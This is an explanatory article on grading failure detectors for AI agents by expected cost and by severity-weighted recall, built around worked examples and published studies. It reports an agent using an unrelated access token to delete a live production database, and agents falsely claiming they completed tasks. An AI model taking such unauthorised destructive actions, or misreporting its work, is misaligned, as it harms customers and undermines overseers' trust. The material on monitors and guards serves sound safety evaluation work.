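# Severity-Weighted and Cost-Sensitive Scoring of Failure Detectors

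## What is a failure detector, and why is counting its errors not enough?

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks by taking actions such as running commands, editing files or placing orders. It acts on expectations of what each action will do, and these are sometimes wrong. A failure detector is any signal that warns of such an error, such as a measure of the agent's own uncertainty or a second model that reads the agent's work. Severity-weighted and cost-sensitive scoring grade a detector by the interruptions it causes and the harm done by the errors it misses, whereas ordinary scoring counts its mistakes.

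PocketOS, a small company that makes car rental software, experienced this kind of error on 24 April 2026. Its coding agent, Cursor, was running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 and working in a staging environment, a test copy of the software where mistakes should do no harm. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the agent hit a credential problem, found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the live database at Railway, the company's cloud host. Nine seconds later, PocketOS had no live database and, as far as it could tell, no backups.

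According to the AI Incident Database, a public register of such cases, the agent wrongly guessed that a deletion in staging would not affect production, the live system that customers use, and did not check. That explanation comes from text the agent generated when the company's founder, Jer Crane, asked what had happened, and a language model's account of its own earlier steps is weak evidence about them. But the explanation is consistent with Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, in which Abdelwahab writes that agents often misunderstand the difference between staging and production.

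For some days nobody outside Railway could tell whether the loss was permanent. Deletions made through Railway's dashboard took effect after 48 hours, but the programming interface that the agent called deleted the data immediately, and Abdelwahab said there was "no way to undo it". Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports that Railway first indicated that it could not recover the data. Railway had recovered it by 27 April. In the meantime, PocketOS's customers had lost reservations, and some could not find the records of people who had come to pick up a car.

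Similar mistakes have done less harm in some cases and more in others. In November 2026 an agent that was supposed to renumber pages deleted a year of a law professor's lecture notes, and he recovered them from Dropbox, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. A month earlier an agent reportedly wiped the finished edit of a Swedish television season. The backup system had failed, so the producers had to cut the season again from raw footage. The cause is disputed. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* reports that the broadcaster, TV4, blamed "the human factor" and not AI. The harm from each deletion depended largely on whether a copy survived elsewhere.

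### From a forecast to a flag

An agent works in a loop. The model reads the task and the results of earlier actions, then writes the next action, often after a few lines of reasoning. The surrounding software runs the action and returns the result to the model. Sometimes the reasoning includes an explicit forecast, such as that a command will remove only the test volume. More often the action only implies a forecast. For example, deleting a volume to fix a staging problem makes sense only if the volume belongs to staging.

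An agent makes a misprediction when it wrongly predicts what its own action will do. Many mispredictions are harmless. For example, an agent might look for a file in the wrong folder, get an error message and try another folder. A misprediction is harmful when the action would cause damage if carried out. An agent that correctly predicts the damage and acts anyway has not made a misprediction, and catching that behavior is a different problem.

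Most detectors produce a number, and someone has to decide how high it must be before anything happens. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, describes one way to get from the number to an alarm. A small model, trained only on runs that went well, predicts what the agent's next step will look like: an encoding of its text, the uncertainty in its choice of words, and details such as the tool it calls and the time it takes. The squared gap between the prediction and the real step, on a common scale, is the surprise *q*ₜ at step *t*. One odd step proves little, so the monitor keeps a running total:

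*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *z*(*q*ₜ) − κ)

Here *z*(*q*ₜ) is the standardised surprise, and κ is an allowance that stops ordinary noise from accumulating. The monitor keeps one such total for each kind of signal and raises an alarm when the largest passes a threshold θ. Dubey sets θ from a false-alarm budget. With a budget of 5%, only 5% of held-out healthy runs ever exceed θ.

Dubey's monitor scores steps that the agent has already taken. To prevent a deletion like the one at PocketOS, a detector has to score the action before the agent takes it. If the score passes the threshold, the software flags the action, which means pausing it until a person or a slower, stricter check has reviewed it.

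### The usual measures

Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, of which 200 are harmful mispredictions, or failures, and the other 9,800 would do no harm. The prevalence of failure, or the share of proposed actions that are failures, is 2%. Two detectors, A and B, score every action.

A miss is a failure that the detector did not flag. A false alarm is a flag on an action that would have done no harm. Detector A misses 20 failures and raises 490 false alarms; detector B misses 50 and raises 980. Evaluators usually turn such counts into two rates:

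- Recall is the share of failures that the detector flags. It is 180/200 = 90% for A and 150/200 = 75% for B.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that the detector flags. It is 490/9,800 = 5% for A and 980/9,800 = 10% for B.

A makes 510 errors in total and B makes 1,030, while a policy of never flagging anything makes only 200. Ranking by total errors would favor that policy over both detectors, because failures are rare and a needless pause counts the same as a missed failure. Evaluators therefore report the two rates separately.

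Reviewers also care about precision, the share of flags that are correct. A raises 670 flags, of which 180 are correct, so its precision is 27%. For B it is 150 out of 1,130, or 13%. Precision depends heavily on prevalence. If failures were ten times as common and A's detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, its precision would rise to about 82%.

All these figures describe a detector at one threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more failures but raises more false alarms. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers commonly report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots recall against the false-alarm rate as the threshold changes. This area is the chance that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless action. Random scores give 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

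AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't measure calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a detector is well calibrated, about one in five of the actions it gives a 20% chance of failure would fail. Halving every probability leaves the AUROC unchanged but makes a calibrated detector's probabilities too low. Calibration matters when someone wants to set the threshold at a particular probability of failure.

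### What studies of agents report

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) is a good example of current practice. It studies false success, in which an agent reports that it has finished a task but the state of the system shows that it has not. For example, an airline agent tells a customer that it has processed a $686 refund, but the database has no record of one. Advani used 9,876 recorded runs from tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, with agents from eight model families. The agent failed in 1,730 of the runs and claimed success in 616 of those failures.

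Advani then compared two ways of finding these cases: having a language model read the run and judge whether the agent had completed the task, and training simple classifiers on patterns in the text. Across five judge models and several prompt styles, no judge exceeded an AUROC of 0.65, apparently because confident closing language misled them. The classifiers reached about 0.83 on tasks absent from their training data. On AppWorld, a second benchmark built around personal apps, a classifier reached 0.95, but there it had to separate false successes from failures that the agent reported, rather than failures from successes. The judges were models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

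Besides AUROC, Advani reports recall and precision at fixed flag rates, for reviewers who have time to check only the most suspicious 5%, 10% or 20% of runs. At 10%, the classifier catches 72% of false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. Half of the classifier's flags are right, compared with 58% of the judge's. Advani concludes that the classifier finds four to eight times as many false successes for the same amount of review.

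The figures do not support a ratio that large, because the two results come from data with different proportions of failures. Prevalence equals precision times flag rate divided by recall, which gives about 7% for the classifier and about 45% for the judge. The second figure fits the smaller set of runs on which Advani tested the judges, with roughly 95 false successes and 105 true ones. When 45% of runs are failures, even a perfect judge that flags 10% of runs can catch no more than 22% of the failures. The higher prevalence also raises the judge's precision, which would be about 11% at a prevalence of 7% with the same recall and false-alarm rate. AUROC does not depend on prevalence, so there is still good reason to think the classifier ranks runs better than the judges do, but the size of its advantage at a given flag rate is unknown.

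AUROC can also mislead. Dubey applied one monitor, unchanged, to two benchmarks that other researchers had built. On ATBench it had an AUROC of 0.779 and caught 31% of unsafe runs. On AFTraj-2K its AUROC was nearly as high, 0.745, but at a false-alarm budget of 5% it caught only 4.8% of failures, about as many as flagging 5% of runs at random would catch. Dubey attributes this to timing, because 61% of the failures in AFTraj-2K end within three steps of going wrong, and a running total needs more steps than that to build up. Someone who saw only the two AUROC figures would expect the monitor to be about equally useful on both benchmarks.

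Reporting recall at a realistic flag rate or false-alarm budget, as both papers do, fixes much of this. Dubey also breaks recall down by type of failure. On ATBench, the monitor catches 51% of the runs in which an agent used more privileges than it should have, and 4% of those in which it gave inaccurate information. But this breakdown doesn't measure how much harm each failure did. Recall, precision and AUROC all count each failure once, so a refund that never arrives counts the same as a return request that nobody filed, regardless of how much each harmed the customer.

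### Two detectors, sorted by harm

The 200 failures in the example also differ in severity. Suppose 150 are minor, such as a misfiled document that takes a minute to move back. Another 40 are serious, such as a database outage that takes an engineer a day to fix by restoring from a backup. The last 10 are irreversible, such as the deletion of the only copy of a file.

| | Minor | Serious | Irreversible | All failures | False alarms |
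|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number among 10,000 actions | 150 | 40 | 10 | 200 | |
| Misses of detector A | 8 | 6 | 6 | 20 | 490 |
| Misses of detector B | 45 | 5 | 0 | 50 | 980 |

A's recall is 90% mostly because it catches 142 of the 150 minor failures. It misses six of the ten irreversible ones. B catches far fewer minor failures and about as many serious ones as A, but it catches every irreversible failure.

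A detector could easily end up like detector A. Three-quarters of the failures are minor, so a developer who tunes a detector for recall gains most by catching minor failures. Destructive actions can also look normal. The call that deleted the PocketOS database carried a valid token, and Abdelwahab writes that Railway's system handled it as it would have handled a routine deployment script.

B cannot beat A on any of the measures above at these thresholds, because A has the higher recall and the lower false-alarm rate. A comes out ahead on any score, including precision, that uses only those two rates and the prevalence, and that improves when recall rises or false alarms fall.

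AUROC is no more sensitive to severity. With 200 failures and 9,800 harmless actions, there are 1,960,000 pairs to compare, and the ten irreversible failures appear in only 98,000 of them, or 5%. A detector that ranked every minor and serious failure above all the harmless actions, and every irreversible failure below them, would have an AUROC of 0.95. Most readers would consider that excellent, but the detector would be useless against the failures that matter most. AUROC also implicitly assumes a particular trade-off between misses and false alarms.

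Choosing B means accepting 490 more false alarms and 37 more minor misses to stop six more irreversible failures and one more serious one. Whether that is better depends on how much worse an irreversible failure is than a minor one, and on how bad a needless pause is. The counts don't include either value, so someone has to supply both, and people with different things at stake will choose different values. How can a single score rank the two detectors without hiding that judgement from the people who rely on the score?

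## How are misses and false alarms combined into one expected cost?

Each proposed action has one of four outcomes: the detector flags or misses a failure, or it flags or passes a harmless action. To get a single score, an evaluator assigns a cost to each outcome and averages the costs over all the actions, which gives the expected cost. Anyone who disagrees with the assigned costs can change them and recalculate the score.

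### The cost matrix

Suppose that pausing an action for review takes $4 of someone's time, whether or not the flag is right, and that a missed failure does $204 of damage. The 200 failures in the running example differ in severity, but one price for all of them is the simplest place to start. The four prices form a cost matrix:

| | The action is a failure | The action is harmless |
|---|---|---|
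| Detector flags it | Correct flag: $4 | False alarm: $4 |
| Detector passes it | Miss: $204 | Correct pass: $0 |

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, requires a mistake to cost more than the correct decision about the same action. A bad review process can break this rule. If reviewers approved every flagged action, a correct flag would cost $208, the damage plus a wasted pause, and the cheapest policy would be never to flag anything.

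Only the difference in cost between the wrong and right decisions in each column affects which detector is cheaper. Ling and Sheng (2008), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, therefore subtract the cost of the right decision from both entries in its column. In the left column, the net cost of a miss is $204 − $4 = $200. In the right column, a false alarm still costs $4. The cost ratio is 200/4, or 50.

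Subtracting the $4 cost of a correct flag from the cost of every failure, caught or missed, doesn't change the difference between detectors, because the number of failures is the same for both. Before the subtraction, detector A costs $6,760 (20 misses at $204 and 670 flags at $4) and detector B costs $14,720. Afterward, they cost $5,960 and $13,920. Both totals fall by $800, the cost of correctly flagging all 200 failures, so the gap between them stays the same. The unit of cost doesn't affect the comparison either, so it is convenient to measure costs in false alarms, with a false alarm costing 1 and a miss costing 50.

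Net prices have a limit, which Elkan illustrates with a badly built cost matrix. The matrix came with the German credit dataset of loan applicants, and it assigned a cost of 5 to lending to someone who defaults, 1 to refusing someone who would have repaid, and 0 to a correct decision. Elkan objects that refusing a loan leaves the bank with the same money whoever applied, so refusing a good applicant should cost the same as refusing a bad one. One customer for each of the four combinations of decision and outcome would leave the bank down by 4, and four borrowers who repay would leave it up by 4. The difference is 8, but the matrix gives costs of 6 and 0.

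Even so, this matrix leads to the right loan decisions, because the differences within its columns are correct. It fails only when someone compares groups with different numbers of good borrowers. Similarly, net costs can rank failure detectors on the same actions, but a team needs the full costs to tell whether its agent cost more in June than in May.

### The formula and the baseline

Write π for the prevalence, *m* for the miss rate (one minus recall) and *f* for the false-alarm rate. A share π × *m* of all actions ends in a miss, and a share (1 − π) × *f* ends in a false alarm. Multiplying each share by its price gives:

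expected cost = π × (net cost of a miss) × *m* + (1 − π) × (cost of a false alarm) × *f*

A's expected cost is 0.02 × 50 × 0.10 + 0.98 × 1 × 0.05 = 0.149 per action, or 1,490 over the 10,000 actions. B's is 0.348 per action, or 3,480 in total.

An expected cost of 1,490 is hard to judge without a baseline. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (Ferrer, 2022) divides the expected cost by that of the best system that makes the same decision every time. For a failure detector, that system flags either everything or nothing, whichever has the lower expected cost.

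| Policy | Misses | False alarms | Total cost at 50:1 | Normalised cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 20 | 490 | 1,490 | 0.15 |
| Detector B | 50 | 980 | 3,480 | 0.36 |
| Flag all | 0 | 9,800 | 9,800 | 1.00 |
| Flag none | 200 | 0 | 10,000 | 1.02 |

Flagging everything costs 9,800 rather than 10,000 because the 200 correct flags are free at net prices. A's errors cost 15% as much as reviewing everything, and B's cost 36% as much. A detector that scores above 1 is worse than no detector, and Ferrer advises discarding it or fixing its threshold.

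Other ways of scaling the cost can make a detector look better than it is. The weighted accuracy in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) weights each case according to the cost of an error, then divides the weight of the correct decisions by the total weight. On this scale A scores 0.92 and B scores 0.82, but flagging everything already scores 0.51. Net benefit, a measure from clinical prediction, rearranges the terms of expected cost.

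Since A makes fewer errors of both kinds, B can only win if some misses cost more than others.

### The best threshold

The same prices determine when a detector should flag an action. Suppose an action has probability *p* of being a failure. Flagging it wastes a pause if the action is harmless, so the expected net cost of flagging is (1 − *p*) × (cost of a false alarm). Passing it has an expected net cost of *p* × (net cost of a miss). Flagging is worthwhile when the second amount is at least as large as the first, which happens when

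*p* ≥ 1 / (1 + cost ratio)

The right-hand side is the threshold probability. It is 50% when the costs are equal, about 9% at a cost ratio of 10, and just under 2% (1/51) at a ratio of 50. At that last threshold, a detector should flag an action that is 97% likely to be harmless. Elkan similarly notes that it can be rational to refuse a large credit card payment that is most likely legitimate.

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the cost of a miss to the cost of a false alarm, so dollar figures are unnecessary. A team that can't price a lost file or an interrupted engineer still has to say how many needless interruptions it would accept to prevent one failure.

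The rule works only if the detector's probabilities are calibrated. Suppose a detector always reports half the true probability. With the threshold set at 1/51, it will flag an action only when the true probability is at least 2/51, or 3.9%. That would be the right threshold for a cost ratio of 24.5, so the effect is the same as roughly halving the cost the team assigned to a miss. If a detector ranks actions well but its probabilities are unreliable, a simple remedy, which Ling and Sheng describe, is to try many thresholds on labeled data and keep the one with the lowest total cost.

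However, a system that always reports the average rate is perfectly calibrated but useless, as Ferrer and Ramos (2024) point out in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*. In the running example, such a detector would give every action a 2% chance of failure. That is slightly above the flagging threshold of 1/51, so the detector would flag all 10,000 actions and have a normalised cost of exactly 1. Ferrer and Ramos argue that a somewhat miscalibrated detector can easily be more useful, and that detectors should be judged by the cost of the decisions people make with their probabilities.

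### Accuracy as a special case

If a miss and a false alarm both cost 1, the expected cost is the share of decisions that are wrong, or one minus accuracy. The policy with the lowest cost is then "flag none", which makes 200 errors. The normalised costs are 2.55 for A and 5.15 for B. A has a lower expected cost than "flag none" once a miss costs about 2.7 times as much as a false alarm.

Studies that use expected cost sometimes still assign equal costs to misses and false alarms. *A Fair and Transparent Framework for Speech-Based Depression Detection* (2026) recommends that clinical experts set the costs of missing a depressed patient and of wrongly flagging a healthy one. In its comparison between men and women, however, it sets both costs to 1 and notes that the measure then reduces to the error rate. Readers can at least see this choice, which they couldn't if the paper had reported only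 accuracy.

### Publishing the prices in advance

Ferrer (2025), in *No Need for Ad-Hoc Substitutes*, finds that machine learning researchers rarely use expected cost in its general form. Speech researchers are an exception. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run public evaluations of speaker recognition since 1996. In these evaluations, a system gets recordings of a target person and has to decide whether that person is speaking in a separate test recording.

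The plan that NIST (2024) issued for its 2024 evaluation gives the whole cost function. A miss costs 1 and a false alarm costs 1. The assumed share of test recordings that contain the target is 1% in one version of the score and 0.5% in the other, whatever the share in the actual test data. NIST divides each cost by that of the better constant policy, which here is always to answer no. The result simplifies to

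normalised cost = *m* + β × *f*, where β = (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss) × (1 − π)/π

With NIST's values, β is 99 or 199. The final score averages the costs for these two values, then averages the result over groups of trials, such as men and women or matching and different languages.

The score is very strict about false alarms, even with equal costs for the two errors, because it assumes that targets are rare. In the version that assumes 1% targets, a system that never missed the target and wrongly accepted 1% of other speakers would score 0.99, barely better than answering no every time. In the running example, β is 0.98 because the cost ratio of 50 almost exactly cancels the rarity of failures. Judging how either score treats false alarms therefore requires knowing the prevalence as well as the two costs.

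NIST also fixes the threshold. Systems report a log-likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the recording favors the target, and NIST counts a detection when this ratio exceeds the logarithm of β, about 4.6 or 5.3. A system that ranks recordings well but reports ratios on the wrong scale will therefore score worse. NIST separately computes the lowest cost that any threshold would have given. The difference between the two costs is the amount added by a badly placed threshold. TidyVoice's *Evaluation Plan*, for a 2026 speech challenge, uses the same equal costs and 1% assumption, but only to compute this lowest cost.

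Because NIST publishes the values in advance, participants cannot choose a ratio that favors their own systems. The values are still choices, and NIST revises them. *The 2024 NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation* (Greenberg, Diduch and colleagues, 2025) lists updated cost parameters among that year's changes, so scores from different years may not be comparable.

### A guard that escalates almost everything

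*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) applies expected cost to a guard for coding agents. The guard gives each proposed action a risk score from 0 to 100, using fixed rules for clear cases and a language model for the rest, and escalates the action to a person if the score reaches a threshold. Turan labeled 125 actions by hand: 42 were safe, 52 needed approval and 31 should have been blocked. Escalating an action costs 1 if it was safe or should have been blocked. Letting an action through costs 5 if it needed approval and 50 if it should have been blocked.

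Escalating almost everything had the lowest expected cost. The best threshold was 0 with Anthropic's smaller Haiku model as the scorer and 10 with the stronger Sonnet. Turan concludes that the guard can't safely decide by itself on inputs this difficult.

The two constant policies show how strongly the set-up favors escalation. Flagging all 125 actions costs 42 for the safe ones and 31 for those to be blocked, or 73/125 = 0.584 per action. Flagging none costs 52 × 5 + 31 × 50 = 1,810, or 14.48 per action, about 25 times as much. A guard can improve on 0.584 only by letting some of the 42 safe actions through. If it let through all 42 but also one of the 31 actions to be blocked, it would save 42 and add 49, so almost any real guard would do worse on this test than flagging everything.

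Turan acknowledges that the 50:1 ratio is a chosen value and that a less extreme one would move the best policy away from escalating everything. The best policy depends just as much on the makeup of the test set, where two-thirds of the actions (83 of 125) are dangerous. Even if every net cost were 1, flagging every action would be better than flagging none, because it would produce 42 errors instead of 83. Turan chose the actions to be difficult, and people who use coding agents presumably see a far smaller share of dangerous ones.

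Ling and Sheng note that prevalence and cost are interchangeable in the formula. The odds of a failure are 2 to 98 at a prevalence of 2% and 83 to 42 in Turan's set, which is about 97 times as high. The average net cost of a miss in the set is about 21, so raising the odds 97-fold has the same effect on the best policy as raising that cost to about 2,000.

### Reweighting to a realistic prevalence

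Correcting for an unrealistic test set takes three steps:

1. Measure the miss rate on the dangerous actions and the false-alarm rate on the safe ones.
2. Estimate how common dangerous actions are where the detector will run.
3. Put that prevalence into the formula in place of the test set's.

Ferrer recommends this over adding or discarding test cases because it uses all the data. Weighting each action is equivalent. To bring Turan's set to a prevalence of 2%, each safe action must count about 97 times as much as each dangerous one. At that prevalence, with Turan's own costs and the same mix of dangerous actions, flagging every action has an expected cost of 0.99 per action, and flagging none has an expected cost of 0.44. The ranking of the two policies reverses at a prevalence of about 4.5%.

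Published error rates for another guard show how much this can change a verdict. Anthropic offers an auto mode for its coding agent, Claude Code, in which classifiers take over approvals from the user. They are there to catch cases such as an agent misreading an instruction and deleting remote branches of a code repository. According to Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, Anthropic measured a false-alarm rate of 0.4% on real traffic and a miss rate of 17% on real "overeager" actions, in which the agent did something the user hadn't intended. The two rates come from different collections of actions, so the evaluator has to supply the prevalence. At a flat 50:1 ratio, the costs per action are:

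| Prevalence | The guard | Flag all | Flag none | Normalised cost of the guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66.4%, as in Turan's set | 5.65 | 0.34 | 33.2 | 16.8 |
| 2% | 0.17 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.18 |
| 0.1% | 0.012 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

With the same error rates and prices, the guard can cost 17 times as much as reviewing everything or less than a fifth as much, depending on the share of actions that are dangerous. Reviewing everything is cheaper when that share is more than about 10%.

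A detector's probabilities need the same correction. Elkan proves a formula for this, which is easiest to use with odds. It multiplies the odds of failure the detector reports by the odds of failure in deployment, then divides by the odds of failure in its training data. If a detector tuned on a set like Turan's reports a 50% chance of failure, the true chance at a prevalence of 2% is about 1%. That is below the threshold of 1/51, so the right decision is to let the action pass.

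All of this assumes that the safe and dangerous actions in the test resemble those in deployment. Turan's set deliberately departs from that assumption, since 12 of its 42 safe actions were included because they look alarming, such as deleting a folder of downloaded packages that the agent can easily reinstall. The guard's false-alarm rate on ordinary work is probably much lower, but measuring it would require a sample of ordinary actions, because reweighting the two classes can't recover it.

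The prevalence also depends on who labels the actions. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions in three roles, as a cautious, a pragmatic and a compliance-minded reviewer. Their agreement was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The cautious reviewer called 45 actions safe, which makes 64% dangerous, while the pragmatic one called 87 safe, which makes 30% dangerous. Human reviewers might disagree more or less, but disagreement about what counts as a failure will change the expected cost even when everyone assigns the same costs to misses and false alarms.

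Expected cost also assigns every flag the same cost, however many there are. Turan simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes up to a set number of reviews and then becomes less reliable with each further one. When that number was 25, escalating all 125 actions let 57% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 42% when the guard escalated only 64% of actions. This pattern follows from the assumed fatigue, which Turan didn't test on people. But if real reviewers tire similarly, flag all is worse than its cost of 0.584 suggests, because that figure assumes a person catches every flagged failure.

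### Agents that decide when to escalate

An agent can also act as its own failure detector and ask a person for help when it is unsure. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, studied how well language models make this decision. In their model the agent predicts what a person would choose and then either acts on the prediction or escalates. Every escalation costs *c*ₗ in human labor, and acting on a wrong prediction costs *c*_w. If the agent's estimate of its own accuracy is calibrated, the expected cost is lowest when it escalates whenever that estimate is below

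τ* = 1 − *c*ₗ/*c*_w

In the proof, escalating a single case has a cost of *c*ₗ, and acting on it has an average cost of (1 − *p*) × *c*_w, where *p* is now the probability of being right. The two costs are equal at τ*.

This is equivalent to the threshold 1/(1 + cost ratio), but it uses a gross ratio instead of a net one. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju charge for every escalation, including those that prevent an error, and divide the full cost of an error by the cost of an escalation. The net ratio subtracts the cost of a correct escalation from the cost of an error before dividing, so it is always lower by 1. In their main example, an error costs four times as much as an escalation, so the gross ratio is 4 and the net ratio is 3. Under both conventions, the system should escalate when the chance of an error is above 25%. Putting the gross ratio into the net formula would give 20%. This mistake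 hardly matters at a gross ratio of 50, where it moves the threshold from 2% to 1.96%, but it can change many decisions at low ratios.

Both versions assume that the person is always right. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) drops that assumption for an agent that hands its work to a stronger model. If the helper is right with probability *q*, the threshold at the last step, where the agent only decides whether to keep its answer, falls to *q* − *c*ₗ/*c*_w. With a gross ratio of 4 and a helper that is right 90% of the time, the agent should escalate when its own chance of being right is below 65%, compared with 75% for a perfect helper.

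DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also prove that a constant bias in the agent's confidence raises the expected cost, and that a larger bias raises it more. At a gross ratio of 4, an agent that overestimates its accuracy by 10 points will act on cases where its true accuracy is between 65% and 75%. At 65%, acting costs 1.4 times as much as escalating. Underconfidence also raises the expected cost, because the agent escalates cases it should act on.

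Real biases are less regular than that. The study tested eight models on hotel cancellations, loan approvals, toxic comments and film preferences, using records of human decisions. The models were overconfident in 66% of the 304 combinations of model and condition. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with an estimated accuracy of 80% against a true 78%, but in individual conditions the estimate ranged from 38 points too low to 27 points too high.

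To separate confidence from willingness to escalate, the researchers told each model how accurate a simple prediction rule was for the case at hand, without mentioning a cost ratio yet, and found the accuracy at which the model would escalate half the time. This implicit threshold was 53% for GPT-5-mini, 81% for the larger Qwen3.5 model and 92% for Llama 4 Maverick. In terms of net cost ratios, GPT-5-mini behaved as if an error cost about the same as a false alarm, and Llama 4 Maverick as if an error cost about 11 times as much. Two models escalated so readily that their estimated thresholds were above 100%, which no cost ratio could justify. Neither model size nor model family predicted the threshold.

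The researchers then told two of the models that a wrong answer costs four times as much as escalating, and counted how often each made the cheaper choice:

| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No ratio stated | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Ratio stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning, no ratio stated | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| More reasoning and ratio stated | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Stating the ratio made almost no difference to Qwen unless the model also had room to reason. These are small models by late 2026 standards, and stronger ones may follow a stated ratio more closely. Like any plain count, the percentages treat all wrong choices alike. Escalating at 76% accuracy costs 0.04 of an escalation more than acting, while acting at 55% costs 0.8 of an escalation more than escalating, a difference 20 times as large. Computing each model's expected cost would show whether its remaining errors were mostly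 low-cost ones.

Training worked better than instructions. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples that took the accuracy from the prompt, multiplied the error rate by the cost ratio and compared the result with 1. The model then chose correctly in almost every test, including the film task, which was not in its training. When they removed the stated accuracy from the prompt, the model still did the arithmetic correctly, but it used a made-up accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%, and its choices at a cost ratio of 4 were right only 48% to 68% of the time.

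## How should missed failures of different severity be weighted?

So far the running example has treated all 200 failures as equally harmful, and detector A beats detector B however large that harm is. But 150 of the failures are minor, 40 are serious and 10 are irreversible. An evaluator can account for these differences by giving each failure a severity weight, which sets how much missing it counts relative to missing another. The natural weight is the failure's net harm, the damage it would do minus the cost of a correct flag.

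Suppose a missed failure does as much net harm as 1 false alarm if it is minor, 10 if it is serious and 100 if it is irreversible. These values are enough to show how weighting works, though giving irreversible harm a fixed value is disputable.

| | Minor | Serious | Irreversible | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net harm of each failure | 1 | 10 | 100 | |
| Harm of all 200 failures | 150 | 400 | 1,000 | 1,550 |
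| Harm that A misses | 8 | 60 | 600 | 668 |
| Harm that B misses | 45 | 50 | 0 | 95 |

### Three weighted measures

Severity-weighted recall is the share of total harm, rather than of failures, that a detector catches:

severity-weighted recall = 1 − (harm missed / total harm)

It is 1 − 668/1,550 = 0.57 for A and 1 − 95/1,550 = 0.94 for B. Ferzana (2026) calls this the cost detection rate in *Adaptive Cost-Sensitive Machine Learning for Autonomous Robot Navigation Failure Prediction* and reports it with two other measures.

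High-severity recall is ordinary recall computed only on failures above a chosen level of severity. If the cut-off includes serious and irreversible failures, detector A catches 38 of 50 and detector B catches 45.

Cost-weighted F1 also accounts for false alarms. Ordinary F1 combines precision and recall as 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of correct flags, FP false alarms and FN misses. Ferzana weights each correct flag and each miss by 1 + *c*, where *c* is the failure's cost, and each false alarm by 1.

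| | A | B | Flag all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.90 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| High-severity recall | 0.76 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Severity-weighted recall | 0.57 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Cost-weighted F1 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.26 |

All three weighted measures rank B above A, but each omits something relevant. High-severity recall excludes failures below the cut-off and weights all those above it equally, so a detector that missed five irreversible failures would get the same 0.90 as B, which missed five serious ones. Severity-weighted recall covers the whole range of harm but does not count false alarms, so a detector that flags everything gets a perfect score.

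Cost-weighted F1 penalises false alarms, but nobody chose how heavily they count relative to missed failures. For a detector with a score of *F*, one more unit of missed weight lowers the score as much as (2 − *F*)/*F* more false alarms. That is 2.1 false alarms for A and 1.7 for B, so the measure weights misses against false alarms differently for each detector it compares.

Work on agents often uses no weights. *DreamGuard* (2026), for example, presents a guard that forecasts the risk of an agent's actions, and evaluates it by the share of unsafe runs in which it intervened at least once, the false-alarm rate and plain F1, so every unsafe run counts the same.

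One reason may be that weighting needs more data. The total harm includes the harm of failures that the detector caught, and when a reviewer stops an action, someone has to estimate the damage it would have done. *PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by simulating fraud on Pix, Brazil's instant payment system. The simulator records whether each payment is fraudulent, which a real bank never learns about the payments it blocks, so the researchers can measure losses as a share of the victims' money.

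### The ranking reverses

Adding false alarms at 1 unit each gives the expected cost. Over the 10,000 actions, this is 668 + 490 = 1,158 units for A and 95 + 980 = 1,075 for B, so B now has the lower expected cost.

An evaluator who knew only the average harm of a failure would reach the opposite conclusion. The average is 1,550/200 = 7.75. With every miss weighted at 7.75, A's 20 misses add 155 and B's 50 misses add 387.5, bringing the totals to 645 for A and 1,367.5 for B.

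*Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers* (Lombardo, Casoli and colleagues, 2025) explains why the average harm of all failures misleads. This average gives the right total only if it equals the average harm of the failures that the detector missed. A's misses have an average harm of 33.4, and B's have an average of 1.9. Because the average harm of a miss can vary this much, the counts of misses and false alarms are not enough to work out the cost.

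Lombardo and colleagues also tested how often this matters, using data on customers who might cancel a service and borrowers who might default. They ranked simulated sets of predictions by average costs and by the true cost of each case. The two rankings agreed closely in almost every scenario, even when individual costs varied widely. They no longer agreed when about 2% of customers or fewer brought in at least 60% of the revenue, but they still agreed fairly well when the big customers made up at least 5% of all customers.

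A detector with a systematic blind spot can make the average misleading even when harm is less concentrated than in the researchers' worst cases. That happens here, although the irreversible failures are 5% of all failures and carry 65% of the harm, a concentration at which the average should be safe by the researchers' standard. They generated their predictions at random, so errors were no more likely to fall on severe cases than on mild ones, whereas A's misses fall mostly on severe ones.

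B's advantage is also modest. Flagging nothing is now the better of the two constant policies, with a cost of 1,550 at these weights, so the normalised costs are 0.75 for A and 0.69 for B. Most of B's cost comes from its 980 false alarms.

### Comparing the plain and weighted miss rates

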